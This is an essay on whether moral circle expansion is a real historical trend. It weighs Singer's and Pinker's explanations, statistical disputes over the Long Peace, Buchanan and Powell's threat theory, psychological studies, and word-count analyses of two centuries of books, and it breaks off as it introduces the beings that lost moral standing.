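# Is moral circle expansion a real historical trend? Singer, Pinker and their critics

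## The claim, and how Singer and Pinker explain it

Moral circle expansion is the idea that, over history, people have come to treat more kinds of beings as mattering for their own sake, or have given them more weight. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts in that way. Someone whose circle includes dogs thinks hitting a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog, while someone whose circle stops at humans thinks it is wrong only if it affects people, for example by upsetting the owner or making the hitter crueller to others. The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky gave the idea its best-known form in his *History of European Morals* (1869), where he wrote that benevolence begins with the family and then expands to include a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals.

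The philosopher Peter Singer used Lecky's sentence as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and tried to explain why it would be true. The psychologist Steven Pinker later borrowed part of Singer's explanation for *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a book on the decline of violence.

Accounts of moral circle expansion usually combine four claims: moral concern has widened on balance, reason or sympathy caused the widening, the widening was an improvement, and it will continue. A person can accept some of these and reject others, though people who accept one often think they have accepted all four. A historian who credits railways and trade treaties can agree that concern has widened but deny that reason or sympathy caused it. Someone who thinks animals have no moral standing can agree that concern has spread to animals and call that a mistake. The philosophers Allen Buchanan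 and Russell Powell defend moral progress but deny that it happens automatically. The prediction that the widening will continue depends heavily on what caused it, because if the cause was prosperity, for example, a decline in prosperity could stop or reverse it.

The words "on balance" create a difficulty even for the plain claim about the record. A moral circle has width (which beings count at all) and depth (how much each of them counts). Suppose two societies, Arden and Brock, both count citizens, foreigners and hens. Each has money for one relief project, which will spare every beneficiary a week of similar pain.

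| Who gets relief | Number | Weight in Arden | Total in Arden | Weight in Brock | Total in Brock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Foreigners | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Hens | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 |

Arden helps the hens and Brock helps its own citizens, though people in both places would answer yes if a survey asked "do animals matter?" Suppose Brock starts giving fish a tiny weight and, in the same year, cuts the weight of foreigners to 0.01. Its circle is now wider, but the foreigners are worse off. Whether Brock's moral concern has "expanded" depends on how one trades width against depth, and Lecky's sequence can't settle that because it describes only width.

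### Singer's argument

Singer starts from biology. Natural selection favours animals that help their kin, who carry many of the same genes. Among clever animals in stable groups, it can also favour helping those who help in return. There may also be a weaker tendency to favour one's own group. Early humans inherited these tendencies, none of which extends to strangers.

Once people begin to talk and reason, they ask each other to justify what they do, whereas a dog can growl at one visitor and wag her tail at another without explaining why. Singer imagines a woman who takes nuts that other members of her tribe have gathered and lets nobody take hers. "It benefits me" won't persuade the others, so she needs a reason the whole group could accept, perhaps that great warriors deserve more nuts. Even if she says this only out of greed, it commits her to accepting that any equally good warrior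 should get the same share, and that she should get less if she fights less well.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, with this small concession as the bottom step. People who step on for a few metres find it hard to get off before the top. Similarly, people who learned to count by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that they were on the way to square roots and irrational numbers. In ethics, he argues, a member of the tribe cannot claim extra weight for her own interests merely because they are hers, or for her village's merely because it is her village. "It is my society" is the same kind of reason, so once she has given up the other two she has no consistent ground for keeping it, and must count the interests of foreigners equally.

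Singer applies the same reasoning to species and arrives at equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests get similar weight, whoever has them. Similar pains therefore count similarly, but a mouse's life need not be worth as much as a human's, because humans have interests in ideas and in their future plans that mice lack. The circle stops expanding at sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Singer's test is to imagine being the one affected, and for a tree or a mountain the result is "a perfect blank". On this view, including trees would make no difference, because they have no interests to weigh.

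His historical examples are less tidy than his argument, which is a strength. In much of Europe, the authorities once confiscated a foreigner's property when he died. The French National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as an offence against human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Code Napoleon partly reversed this by giving inheritance rights only to foreigners whose own countries gave the same rights to the French. France dropped the restriction in 1819, and England did not follow until 1870.

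Most of the philosophical trouble lies in the step from having to justify oneself in impartial terms to giving everyone's interests equal weight, which is a much stronger requirement. The warrior's rule is already impartial in form but lopsided in effect. So is "each society should look after its own", which an ancient Greek could consistently have offered to a Persian, because it gives the Persian the same permission. Singer even allows a rule of this kind for families, under which people may have special duties to their kin so long as they grant that everyone else has such duties too. This raises the question of why a similar rule should not hold for nations.

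In 1981 Singer replied by asking what a rival principle, such as the rule that each society should look after its own, rests on. If its defender says that everyone does better under the rule, then equal consideration is the real foundation and the rule is just a means to it. If the defender simply likes the rule, that liking is one preference among many and is counted along with the others. If the defender says the rule is true regardless of anyone's interests, they must explain what sort of thing such a truth could be and how it could give anyone a reason to act. Singer, following the Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie, thought that nobody had managed this, which left equal consideration as the only candidate.

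In the afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer writes, "I no longer believe that this argument succeeds." It is a description to say that one's interests are one set among many, but a moral claim to say that they are *no more important* than other people's. If moral claims cannot be true, this one is just another preference, with no special authority over how preferences are added up. He also concedes that a person can follow an absolute rule against killing, even when he will die as a result, without violating impartiality. Singer is now more open to objective moral truths, of the kind that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick listed as axioms and Derek Parfit later defended. One of Sidgwick's axioms is that each person must regard anyone else's good as much as his own, impartially viewed.

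This change matters for the history as well as the philosophy. If equal weight followed from the practice of giving reasons, any society that argued long enough would drift towards it. But people have to notice equal weight if it is a separate moral truth, and a society could go on exchanging consistent reasons at the level of "each looks after its own" for a very long time without doing so. Singer still credits reason with moral progress in 2011, but in his revised account consistency alone takes people less far up the escalator than it did in 1981.

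Lecky had written about affections, and Singer knew of a rival account that explains the expansion by feeling. Edward Westermarck, writing early in the twentieth century, thought altruistic sentiment had spread as communities grew from villages into nations. Singer agrees that this helped but doubts it was enough. A broad fondness for strangers puts the person who has it at a disadvantage and brings no benefit in return, so natural selection should have eliminated it. Selection could not eliminate reasoning as easily, because reasoning also helps people find food and avoid danger. On this view, concern for strangers survives as a by-product of intelligence. The argument probably proves less than Singer wants. He himself points out that people still want sex after contraception has separated it from reproduction. Evolved feelings can outlast their function, at least for a while, and sympathy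 for strangers might be another case.

Singer also claims only a modest effect of reasoning on any one person. British patients got their blood from unpaid donors who would never meet them, which shows that altruism towards strangers exists, but 94 percent of the population gave none. People dislike a mismatch between what they say in public and what they do, and Singer thinks this dislike gives reason some influence over conduct. But they can also relieve the discomfort by adopting a convenient belief, as when a slave-owner decides that slaves feel less. So his escalator is mainly a theory of public argument over generations.

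### Pinker's five forces

Pinker's subject is violence, which only partly overlaps with the moral circle. *Swords into Syllogisms*, a rather sceptical review in The New Atlantis, counts six trends, five inner demons, four better angels and five historical forces in his explanation. The forces are the relevant part here. *Leviathan* is Hobbes's name for the state, which punishes attackers and so makes private revenge less necessary. *Commerce* gives people a reason to want their trading partners alive. *Feminization* is the growing influence of women and their interests, as manly honour loses influence. *Cosmopolitanism* covers the reading, travel and mixing that let people see life from someone else's point of view. Pinker takes the *escalator of reason* from Singer.

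Only cosmopolitanism and the escalator of reason directly change who counts morally. Fear of state punishment can stop a robber without making him think better of his victims, and a merchant can trade with customers he despises. Feminization is a mixed case. Women's gain in standing itself widens the circle, but feminization promotes peace by making honour and revenge less attractive, and a man can give up duelling without caring more about foreigners.

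Pinker's version of the escalator starts from self-interest. Someone who wants to talk another person out of attacking him has to offer reasons, and "you shouldn't hurt me" commits him to not hurting the other person, since the reason doesn't depend on who is speaking. This works only if the reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can both harm them and understand what they say. A hen can do neither, and a conquered people can argue but may be unable to retaliate. Pinker's argument is therefore much narrower than Singer's principle, and to include the powerless he needs cosmopolitan sympathy or something like Singer's moral premise.

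To explain why the escalator sped up recently, Pinker points to the long rise in IQ scores, which is concentrated in abstract reasoning. An average teenager today would score about 130 by the standards of 1910. This rise could help explain the rights movements of the later twentieth century, but it cannot explain the Enlightenment campaigns against torture and slavery, which took place before IQ tests existed. Among cosmopolitan influences, Pinker gives much credit to novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Pinker's book in The New York Review of Books in January 2012, complained that it leaves little room to show how such novels had their effect.

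The declines are large. In the figures Waldron takes from the book, fourteenth-century Oxford had more than 100 murders a year per 100,000 people, and England as a whole had 1.43 in 2008–09. Violence caused up to 60 percent of all deaths in societies without a state, compared with at worst between 1 and 5 percent in societies with one. The comparison with stateless societies has drawn heavy criticism. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, a cross-cultural study, cites several researchers who object that Pinker's figures lump together deaths from very different stretches of time and territory.

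Pinker's "rights revolutions" are closer to the idea of a moral circle. He uses the term for the movements of the past half-century on behalf of ethnic minorities, women, children, gay people and animals, and for the declines in lynching, rape, wife-beating, spanking and cruelty to animals that accompanied them.

### The dispute over war

Pinker gives a chapter to the Long Peace, historians' name for the absence of war among great powers and developed states after 1945. Statisticians objected that decades of quiet can be luck when a few rare wars cause most of the deaths. Lewis Richardson, who pioneered the statistics of war, found that about 2 percent of wars account for 80 percent of the deaths.

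Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He used a model with no trend, in which wars break out at a steady average rate and their sizes come from one unchanging, very uneven distribution. The record fits this model, so even if the postwar peace is real, it is still too short to show up in dates and death tolls alone. According to Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, Clauset concluded that the postwar pattern would have to last at least another hundred years before it became statistically unusual. In Nautilus' interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the range at 100 to 140 years and added that a richer model, which included who was fighting and why, might reduce it.

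In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset himself is puzzled that the pattern of interstate wars stayed the same while population, trade, weapons and the number of states all changed so much. One of his suggestions is that whatever suppresses war in the short run may promote it later, through backlash.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used almost the same list of wars but reached a different answer. They modelled the full range of war sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely in 1950. Counting deaths per 100,000 of world population, as Pinker prefers, strengthens the evidence for a change, though Waldron doubts that a larger world population makes 60 million deaths in the Second World War any less terrible.

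Pinker defends the Long Peace in *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to the essayist Nassim Taleb, who had called it a statistical illusion. Pinker answers that the Long Peace is a fact about the past and that he never offered it as a forecast. He argues that luck alone would not explain why conscription and military budgets had shrunk, developed states had stopped planning wars against each other, and territorial conquest had all but vanished. He also separates war from the other declines, since even someone who expects another world war does not expect slave auctions to come back overnight.

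Recent wars have badly weakened the point about conquest. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the latest release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight of those were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) lists the eight, and none sets one great power directly against another. The narrowest version of the Long Peace therefore survives, but the version that includes developed states is much harder to defend. By Pinker's preferred measure, the year's toll was about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, far below the rates of the 1940s. Two or three bad years don't settle Clauset's question,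 but they make the forecast look less secure than it did in 2011.

### Less violence, wider concern?

Even if Pinker is right about every decline in violence, that would not show that the moral circle has grown, because several of the forces he cites reduce killing without changing anyone's view of who matters. An empire that stops raiding among the peoples it has conquered will lower their death rate, but may still treat them as a source of labour. Trade gives people a reason not to harm the partners they need. The New Atlantis remarks that Pinker hardly mentions colonialism. Colonialism was surely commerce too, yet it gave little protection to the people it enslaved or dispossessed. Deterrence has the same limit, since a government can aim missiles at a city and never fire them without caring about the people who live there.

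Some kinds of violence tell us more than others about the moral circle, and total deaths are a poor guide to which. The Uppsala researchers separately count "one-sided" violence, the deliberate killing of civilians. *Conflict trends*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), says deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, largely because of Sudan. These figures bear more closely on who counts morally than the number of soldiers killed does, though they also depend on which armed groups are winning.

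Pinker's best evidence for an expanding moral circle is probably the rights revolutions, especially where the victims had nothing to trade and could not retaliate. Parents do not stop hitting a small child because they fear the child. Governments now forbid some of this violence, so fear of the law explains part of the decline, but children and laboratory animals could not lobby for those laws, so other people must have wanted them.

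## What makes moral concern widen or shrink

Singer and Pinker mainly explain why moral concern would spread, but a theory of the moral circle should also explain why it sometimes contracts. The most developed attempt is Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that humans can develop an inclusive morality, which gives outsiders moral standing, or an exclusive one, which reserves it for the group. Which one people develop depends largely on how dangerous their surroundings are, or seem to be.

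### The case for narrow limits

Buchanan and Powell argue against "evoconservatives", their name for people who think evolution has left humans unable to care much about outsiders. The evoconservative argument starts about 400,000 years ago, when humans began hunting large, dangerous animals with wooden spears. Nobody would join the next hunt if the strongest man kept all the meat from this one, so groups needed rules about sharing and had to punish people who broke them. But punishing leaves the punisher worse off, while everyone else benefits without having to do it. On some models, a willingness to punish can spread only if groups that have it regularly destroy or absorb groups that lack it, which requires frequent lethal fighting. If so, morality evolved for cooperation within groups that were competing with each other, and generosity towards rival groups would have been a handicap.

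The evidence for this fighting is patchy. As Buchanan and Powell admit, archaeologists have found no cave paintings of battles and no skeletons with embedded spear points from the period when morality supposedly emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly thinks real warfare began only with farming. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks cooperation made war possible, rather than the other way round. Buchanan and Powell still find the story plausible, partly because favouritism towards one's own group appears across cultures and in children from about age three.

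Buchanan and Powell object to the conclusions people draw from humans' tribal psychology. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has written that parochial love "may be the most we can accomplish". The legal theorists Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner used similar reasoning to argue against an international legal order built on cosmopolitan principles. But a person can support a law that protects foreigners without loving them, so limits on people's feelings need not limit their institutions. Buchanan and Powell accept that attempts at inclusion will meet resistance, but they deny that inclusive morality is mere aspiration, that it cannot last, or that it has already gone as far as it can. Their main evidence, as Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) explain in the survey *Moral progress*, is that abolition, decolonisation and the movements for human and animal rights all happened, which a fixed tribal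 psychology cannot explain.

### Exclusion as a response to threat

Buchanan and Powell think exclusive morality works like the armour of some water fleas, which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows the fleas down and uses energy, so it is worth having only where something is likely to eat them. Similarly, hostility to outsiders protected early humans from raids and infection but deprived them of trade, marriage partners and allies. Groups that could be hostile in bad times and friendly in good ones would have done better than groups that were always hostile. Because morality can be more or less inclusive, Buchanan and Powell suggest that a dial may be a better comparison than a switch.

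The cues that shift moral attitudes towards exclusion are signs of hostile groups, scarce resources and infectious disease. Buchanan and Powell add "social parasites", meaning newcomers who might take without contributing or who don't follow the group's rules. More cues make exclusive attitudes more likely, though nobody knows exactly how the cues act on a developing mind.

An invented example shows why such a mechanism would be quick to distrust strangers, and how security would make it less so. Suppose that trusting a hostile stranger does 100 units of harm and trusting a friendly one brings 1 unit of benefit. Trust is then worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below about 1 in 100. Now suppose that police, medicine and a market reduce the harm from misplaced trust to 10 units and raise the benefit of a good trade to 5. Trust is then worthwhile at any chance of hostility below 1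 in 3, even if the strangers are no nicer than before.

Trust of this kind is not yet moral concern, since a trader may value customers only as customers. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good because safety makes it possible, but they say people still have to build it. Britain in the age of abolition was richer and safer than it had ever been, with high literacy and a government that responded to public opinion. The abolitionists used these advantages by sending freed slaves on speaking tours to refute the belief that Africans could not reason, putting artists on slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions on board, and giving clergymen ready-made sermons. Singer's argument from consistency also plays a part in this account, but it persuades mostly people who already feel safe.

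A culture can outlast the conditions that made it useful. One account traces the honour culture of the American South to herders who had to deter thieves without police, and that culture persisted long after those conditions had gone.

Buchanan and Powell expect gains to erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have. A politician who wants to turn voters against a minority can use a convincing story about an epidemic, even if there isn't one. People are fairly easy to convince, because they tend to generalise from one violent member of another group to all its members, but not from one kind member. The false belief can then become true, since hostile treatment provokes hostility in return.

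Moral ideas that widen concern can also be used to narrow it. A teachers' manual in Nazi Germany recommended the Golden Rule but restricted it to "racial comrades". Buchanan and Powell see dehumanising propaganda as indirect evidence of earlier progress, because propagandists would only need to persuade people that the victims were less than human if most people already thought that human beings as such deserved consideration.

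Buchanan and Powell recognise other kinds of moral progress besides inclusion, and they don't assume that more inclusion is always better. They count it as progress when people stop condemning harmless things, such as interracial marriage, or start condemning harmful things they had overlooked, such as sexism at work. People can also improve their moral concepts, for example by judging responsibility more by what someone intended and less by what they happened to cause. And they can become more willing to follow norms they already accept. All of these changes involve people's moral capacities. According to Sauer and colleagues, Buchanan and Powell credit the long fall in European murder rates largely to states getting better at keeping the peace, so that change mostly doesn't involve those capacities.

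### How good is the evidence about threat?

In their review of the book, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) called it arguably the most persuasive naturalistic theory of moral progress to date. Plenty of evidence links threat to exclusion, but much of it cannot separate threat from other causes.

Buchanan and Powell rely heavily on work by Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that societies with more infectious disease tend to be more xenophobic and more loyal to the in-group. Such societies are often poorer and worse governed too, so disease may not be the cause. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets made fairer offers. This supports the claim that institutions shape how people treat strangers,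 but it has a similar problem, because the experimenters did not vary how threatened people were.

Evidence about timing is more helpful. Xenophobia rises in severe economic downturns, and outbreaks such as Ebola have led people far from the danger to favour harsh policies towards immigrants. But these are changes in adults over months or years, whereas the water flea comparison is about development. Both effects could be real but have different causes. The comparison with apes is weaker because it is between two species. Chimpanzees, whose food is scattered, raid their neighbours, while bonobos, whose food is abundant, are relatively peaceful. This suggests that scarcity favours hostility, but it doesn't show that a single species can adjust its hostility to conditions.

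I think the most serious problem is that perceived threat counts as threat.

Eugenics flourished in some of the world's richest and safest countries. Buchanan and Powell explain this by noting that eugenicists described the "unfit" as a disease and a drain on resources. That may well be right, but if we treat any exclusion in a safe country as proof that people felt threatened, no case could count against the theory. Buchanan and Powell reply that falsifiability is no longer the gold standard and that critics should ask how much the theory explains. A better test would be to first measure how threatened people feel and then check whether that predicts whom they exclude.

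Exclusion can also happen without fear. Farmers confine hens for profit, and a slave trader could act from greed alone. Buchanan and Powell claim to identify only necessary conditions for inclusion, so their theory allows for such cases. It also allows for a society that grows safer for centuries and still excludes any group it can profitably exploit.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer (2019) objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the conservatives. He argues that if inclusion lasts only in comfortable conditions, it is unrealistic where it matters. Buchanan and Powell can answer that medicine, farming and law have already improved conditions for a great many people. Even so, on their own account, inclusive morality is weakest in wars, famines and epidemics, when outsiders most need it.

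### Two pulls within one person

*Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) describes a conflict within each person between two kinds of psychological force. Centrifugal forces, such as compassion, fairness and a dislike of drawing arbitrary lines between people, push moral concern outward. Centripetal forces, such as attachment, loyalty, a sense of special duty and fear of contamination, pull it back towards family and community. The paper is a theoretical review of psychology and contains no historical data.

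Favoritism toward people like oneself and signs of fairness and helpfulness toward others both appear early in life. Ten-month-olds prefer to take toys from someone who speaks their own language, and infants of 9 to 12 months prefer characters who harm those unlike the infants. But infants of 15 to 19 months look longer at unequal divisions than at equal ones, which psychologists take as a sign that they expected equality. One-year-olds also help unrelated strangers for no obvious reward.

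These findings don't show that either force is innate. A ten-month-old has already heard one language for ten months, and Graham and colleagues accept that experience could be responsible. An infant who expects equal shares also may not expect outsiders to get an equal share.

Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, asked 151 children aged 4 to 10 to place 24 pictures of people, animals and things in circles for "care a lot", "care a little" and "don't care at all". Overall concern did not rise with age, and children of all ages ranked in-groups above out-groups. Older children had wider moral circles, putting fewer pictures under "don't care at all", but they also put fewer under "care a lot". The researchers found the drop in "don't care at all" ratings only in a follow-up analysis.

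Graham and colleagues use the early evidence to argue against Singer. They say he treats concern for those close to us as pure intuition and concern for strangers as pure reason, and they argue that each has both intuitive and rational grounds. Compassion for strangers can be intuitive, and people can give reasons for favouring those close to them. They may have special obligations to them, or local help may be more effective and easier to sustain. This criticism is a little unfair to Singer, who agreed that sympathy had helped to widen concern. He could also accept the argument from effectiveness, since it justifies local help by its results for everyone. Special obligations are a more serious challenge, because they might hold even when helping strangers would do more good.

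### Does concern for strangers come at the expense of family?

Money and time spent on strangers can't be spent on family, but concern may not be limited in this way. Edmund Burke thought that love of one's "little platoon" was the first step towards love of mankind. The psychologist Paul Bloom, by contrast, blames empathy for making our own dead children seem to matter much more than the enemy's.

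Graham and colleagues cite evidence for both views and leave the question open. In some experiments, people who thought about caring for their own became more hostile to a threatening out-group. The hormone oxytocin increased both cooperation within groups and defensive aggression towards outsiders. But people who love their own group do not always hate outsiders, and some psychologists argue that empathy depends on motivation and is not in fixed supply.

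*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies comparing liberals and conservatives. The results show how much findings about ideology and moral concern can depend on the method. The table gives results from the first three studies. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| What participants rated | Participants | Correlation with conservatism |
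|---|---|---|
| Love of family | about 3,400 | 0.065 |
| Love of friends | about 3,400 | −0.065 |
| Love of all others | about 3,400 | −0.20 |
| National security as a value | about 13,000 | 0.46 |
| Peace and equality for all as a value | about 13,000 | −0.41 |
| Identification with country | about 14,200 | 0.28 |
| Identification with all humanity | about 14,200 | −0.34 |

The differences are tiny for family and friends but substantial for nation and humanity. The participants came from a website that attracted far more liberals than conservatives, though nationally representative American data showed a similar pattern. Results from Eastern Europe were more mixed.

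In a smaller study, 131 people divided a fixed number of "moral units" among circles that ran from close family to all things in existence. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). But because the total was fixed, any unit given to an animal left one fewer for humans. The researchers therefore repeated the study with 263 people and no limit on units. The correlation between conservatism and the human share fell to 0.14, and ideology had no significant relationship with the total given to humans, to nonhumans or to everything together. A sample of this size could miss a small difference, but the fixed total seems to have caused much of the apparent competition between humans and nonhumans.

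Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed the question in four Chinese studies, reported in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity...*. Participants rated how much moral concern 18 kinds of people deserved, from 0 to 3. The researchers subtracted the average for people at the fringes, such as foreigners and stigmatised groups, from the average for family and close friends. In the first study, of 301 people, those who identified more with all humanity had a smaller gap (a correlation of −0.37). They gave more concern to people at the fringes and no less to those closest to them.

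In the third study, an experiment with 151 participants, 76 saw a picture of the Earth and read about the human family, while the rest saw a blank image and read about the colour white. The average gap was 1.20 in the first group and 1.58 in the second. That is a large effect, but participants gave their ratings straight after reading a text that made it fairly clear which answer was admirable. A gap can also shrink because people care less about their families, so the separate scores in the first study are better evidence that concern is not zero-sum.

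The fourth study complicates the idea that seeing through other people's eyes widens concern. Identification with humanity was associated with a smaller gap only among people who scored low on perspective-taking. The same was true of people who were less prone to distress at others' suffering. The two traits were so closely correlated in this sample (0.75) that it is hard to say which one mattered.

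Rating a foreigner highly requires no sacrifice, so these ratings don't show what people would do if they had to give something up. Zhao and colleagues note that similar prompts have often had weaker effects in Western studies, many of which asked about donations or other actions that involve a sacrifice. People may be able to care more about strangers without caring less about their families, and still put their families first when food or hospital beds run short.

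### What the two theories predict

Both theories predict that moral concern can widen or shrink. On Buchanan and Powell's account, concern should tend to widen over decades when people become safer and richer, if someone campaigns for it, and narrow when people feel in danger. The groups most likely to be excluded should be those that leaders can portray as diseased, dangerous or parasitic. They describe the recent movement towards inclusion as "not inevitable or perhaps even probable".

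Graham and colleagues also expect people to narrow their moral circles under threat, and cite the conservative shift among Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But their theory gives no reason for the outward force to grow stronger over the centuries, so a lasting expansion would need another cause, such as rising security.

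## What two centuries of books and the excluded groups show

Rising security could have produced a lasting expansion, but that doesn't show that one took place. There were no attitude surveys in 1830, so researchers have turned to books. Two studies of Google's collection of scanned books reached opposite conclusions.

### One library, two answers

*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) measured how closely 84 words were associated with concern rather than indifference in each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s. The words came from six groups of 14: family, in-group members such as colleagues, marginalised people, outsiders such as foreigners and invaders, animals, and natural features such as rivers. The researchers used a computer model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. They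 measured how close each of the 84 words was to 18 words of concern, such as "compassion" and "help", and subtracted how close it was to 11 words of indifference, such as "apathy" and "neglect". They then put the results for all the words on a common scale.

The scores rose modestly over time, with a standardised slope of 0.12 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18), where zero would mean no trend. Words for marginalised people, such as "disabled", "Jew" and "pauper", gained more than words for family and in-groups (a difference of 0.25, interval 0.02 to 0.47) and ended up level with them. Lecky's picture implies that the edge of the circle should catch up with the centre more generally. Leach and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the lowest-scoring words with the highest-scoring ones, though the interval (−0.14 to 0.19) was too wide to rule out a real difference in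 either direction. The scores still rose overall when they left out the words for marginalised people, allowed for English becoming more positive in general, or switched to fiction.

The word lists add some noise. "Concerning" is one of the concern words, so a law "concerning paupers" can make paupers appear closer to concern, however harsh the law is. "Neglected" is one of the indifference words, so a reformer who complains that the nation has neglected its elderly can make the elderly appear closer to indifference. A different list of care words gave a similar result, which is somewhat reassuring. But a sixth of the 84 words name things like beaches and planets, which fall outside Singer's circle.

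Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, simply counted words in about 15 million books from 1800 to 2000. Morally universal words are about care and fairness, while morally communal words are about group loyalty and authority. Jetter, an economist, subtracted the communal share from the universal share. These are the figures for American English:

| Share of all words in American books | 1800–1809 | 1991–2000 |
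|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Communal | 0.65% | 0.72% |
| Universal minus communal, in percentage points | −0.26 | −0.39 |

Slightly more than half of the fall in the net figure came from the growth of communal words. Universal words also became rarer in British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. Communal words became more common in the first three and stayed roughly level in German and Italian. The net figure rose again in the second half of the twentieth century in American and British English, French and Italian. Jetter thinks this may explain why people today believe the circle is expanding, since the language became more universal in their own lifetimes.

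Jetter (2026), the version in The Economic Journal, adds Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books and reports a decline in those languages too. The working paper left them out because the collection has so few early books in these languages. It holds 84 Hebrew books from 1800 to 1819, compared with more than 120,000 French ones.

Both studies can be right, because Leach and colleagues measured whom words of concern are applied to, while Jetter measured how often such words appear. Suppose a volume of sermons from 1830 uses words like "care" and "mercy" 100 times, 95 times about the reader's family and parish and 5 times about foreigners. An equally long book of essays from 1990 uses them 80 times, 50 about family and neighbours and 30 about foreigners. Words of care have become rarer, as Jetter found, but they are applied to foreigners more often, which is the kind of change Leach and colleagues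 were looking for.

Neither study records whom a writer wants to include. "Protect" is one of Jetter's universal words, so "we must protect our children from these foreigners" counts as universal. Leach and colleagues track particular groups, but their list is fixed, so it cannot detect when a new kind of being enters the circle. Neither study shows how people treated these groups.

Jetter's universal list also hides differing trends by adding care words to fairness words. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral words from the same dictionary in English books from 1900 to 2007. When they split the fairness words into two random halves, the halves tended to move in opposite directions over the century (a reliability of −0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Words about harm and care declined gently until about 1960, with bumps during both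 world wars, and climbed steeply after 1980, just as fairness words were falling. The wartime bumps suggest that people write more about harm when there is more of it. The communal half of Jetter's result has somewhat better support, since loyalty words rose throughout the century, though authority words peaked in the late 1960s and then fell.

### Does reasoning favour outsiders?

Jetter also tested the escalator of reason, using words such as "because" and "effect" as a sign of reasoning. When these causal words became more common from one year to the next, both universal and communal words tended to become more common too, but the net figure fell. The published article concludes that reasoning has the stronger link with communal language.

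In the working paper, a 10 percent rise in causal words went with a rise of about 6 percent in both universal and communal words. Much of the fall in the net figure may therefore be arithmetic. If 39 universal words and 65 communal words in every 10,000 both grow by 6 percent, the gap between them also grows by 6 percent, from 26 to about 27.6, even though their ratio stays the same.

The evidence still supports a more modest result, that people who explain themselves more seem to write more about both loyalty and fairness. This counts against the idea that argument by itself favours outsiders, but it fits Singer's later view that consistency alone doesn't rule out "each society should look after its own". Counting uses of "because" is also a crude test of reasoning, since people give bad reasons as well as good ones.

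### Since 2000

Leach and colleagues' data end in the 1990s and Jetter's in 2000, but attitude tests cover later years. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) analysed the answers of 1.4 million people in 33 countries who visited the Project Implicit websites between 2009 and 2019. Self-reported bias fell on all five topics: age, body weight, sexuality, skin tone and race. In the United States, some implicit biases, which the tests infer from automatic responses, also fell. The University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) reports a 65 percent drop in implicit bias about sexuality.

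After more than a decade of steady improvement, American attitudes then worsened. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* draws on 2.5 million respondents. Self-reported bias concerning sexuality, transgender people, race and skin tone rose by between 10 and 108 percent, and implicit bias on these topics rose by 6 to 13 percent. The increases were greater among younger people, whose bias had previously fallen most. The largest percentages can mislead, because self-reported racial bias had reached neutrality in 2020, and a small rise from a low base is a large percentage. The respondents also chose to visit the website, so they may not represent Americans as a whole. And liking one group better than another is different from thinking that the other group's pain matters less.

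Political speech in Germany shows a reversal over a longer period. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify passages about migrants in debates from 1867 to June 2025, and used human-coded passages to correct the models' errors. They found fairly high solidarity after the Second World War and a marked rise in hostility since 2015, when refugee arrivals dominated the debate.

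The hostility since 2015 is real, but it doesn't show that the moral circle has contracted, because it was directed at different migrants. Many of those whom politicians defended around 1950 were ethnic Germans expelled from the east, and politicians often justified solidarity with them by appealing to shared belonging. A politician could have welcomed them and still had little concern for Syrians.

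### The beings that dropped out

Histories of moral progress usually list the slaves, women and animals who gained moral standing. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that these histories leave out those who lost it, above all the gods. In the ancient world, a messenger could tell the legislature that he had met Pan on the road and that Pan resented the city's neglect, and the legislators would listen respectfully and make amends.

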